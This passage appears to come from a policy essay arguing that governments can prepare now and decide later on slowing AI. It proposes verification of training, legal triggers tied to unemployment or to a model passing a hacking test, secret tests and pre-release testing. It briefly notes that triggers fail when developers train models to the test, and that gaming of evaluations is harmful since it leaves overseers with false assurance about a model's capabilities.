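Governments can reduce the risks of acting too early or too late by preparing now and deciding later. AI company employees took this approach in their July statement, in which they asked for tools to slow AI in case they were needed, not for an immediate slowdown. Developing ways to verify what companies are training takes years, and a government could start without first deciding whether dangerous models will arrive in 2028 or 2040.

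Laws can also include triggers. Unemployment payments could automatically last longer once the unemployment rate rose above a set level, which would help if Amodei's warning came true and cost little if it didn't. A law could require government approval for new models once one of them passed a particular hacking test.

Triggers can fail if companies train for the test, or if a model becomes dangerous between two rounds of testing. Secret tests help with the first problem. Lawmakers can address the second by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level and requiring tests of every major model before its release. Annual tests would be too infrequent, since the jump on ARC-AGI-3 took only a few months.
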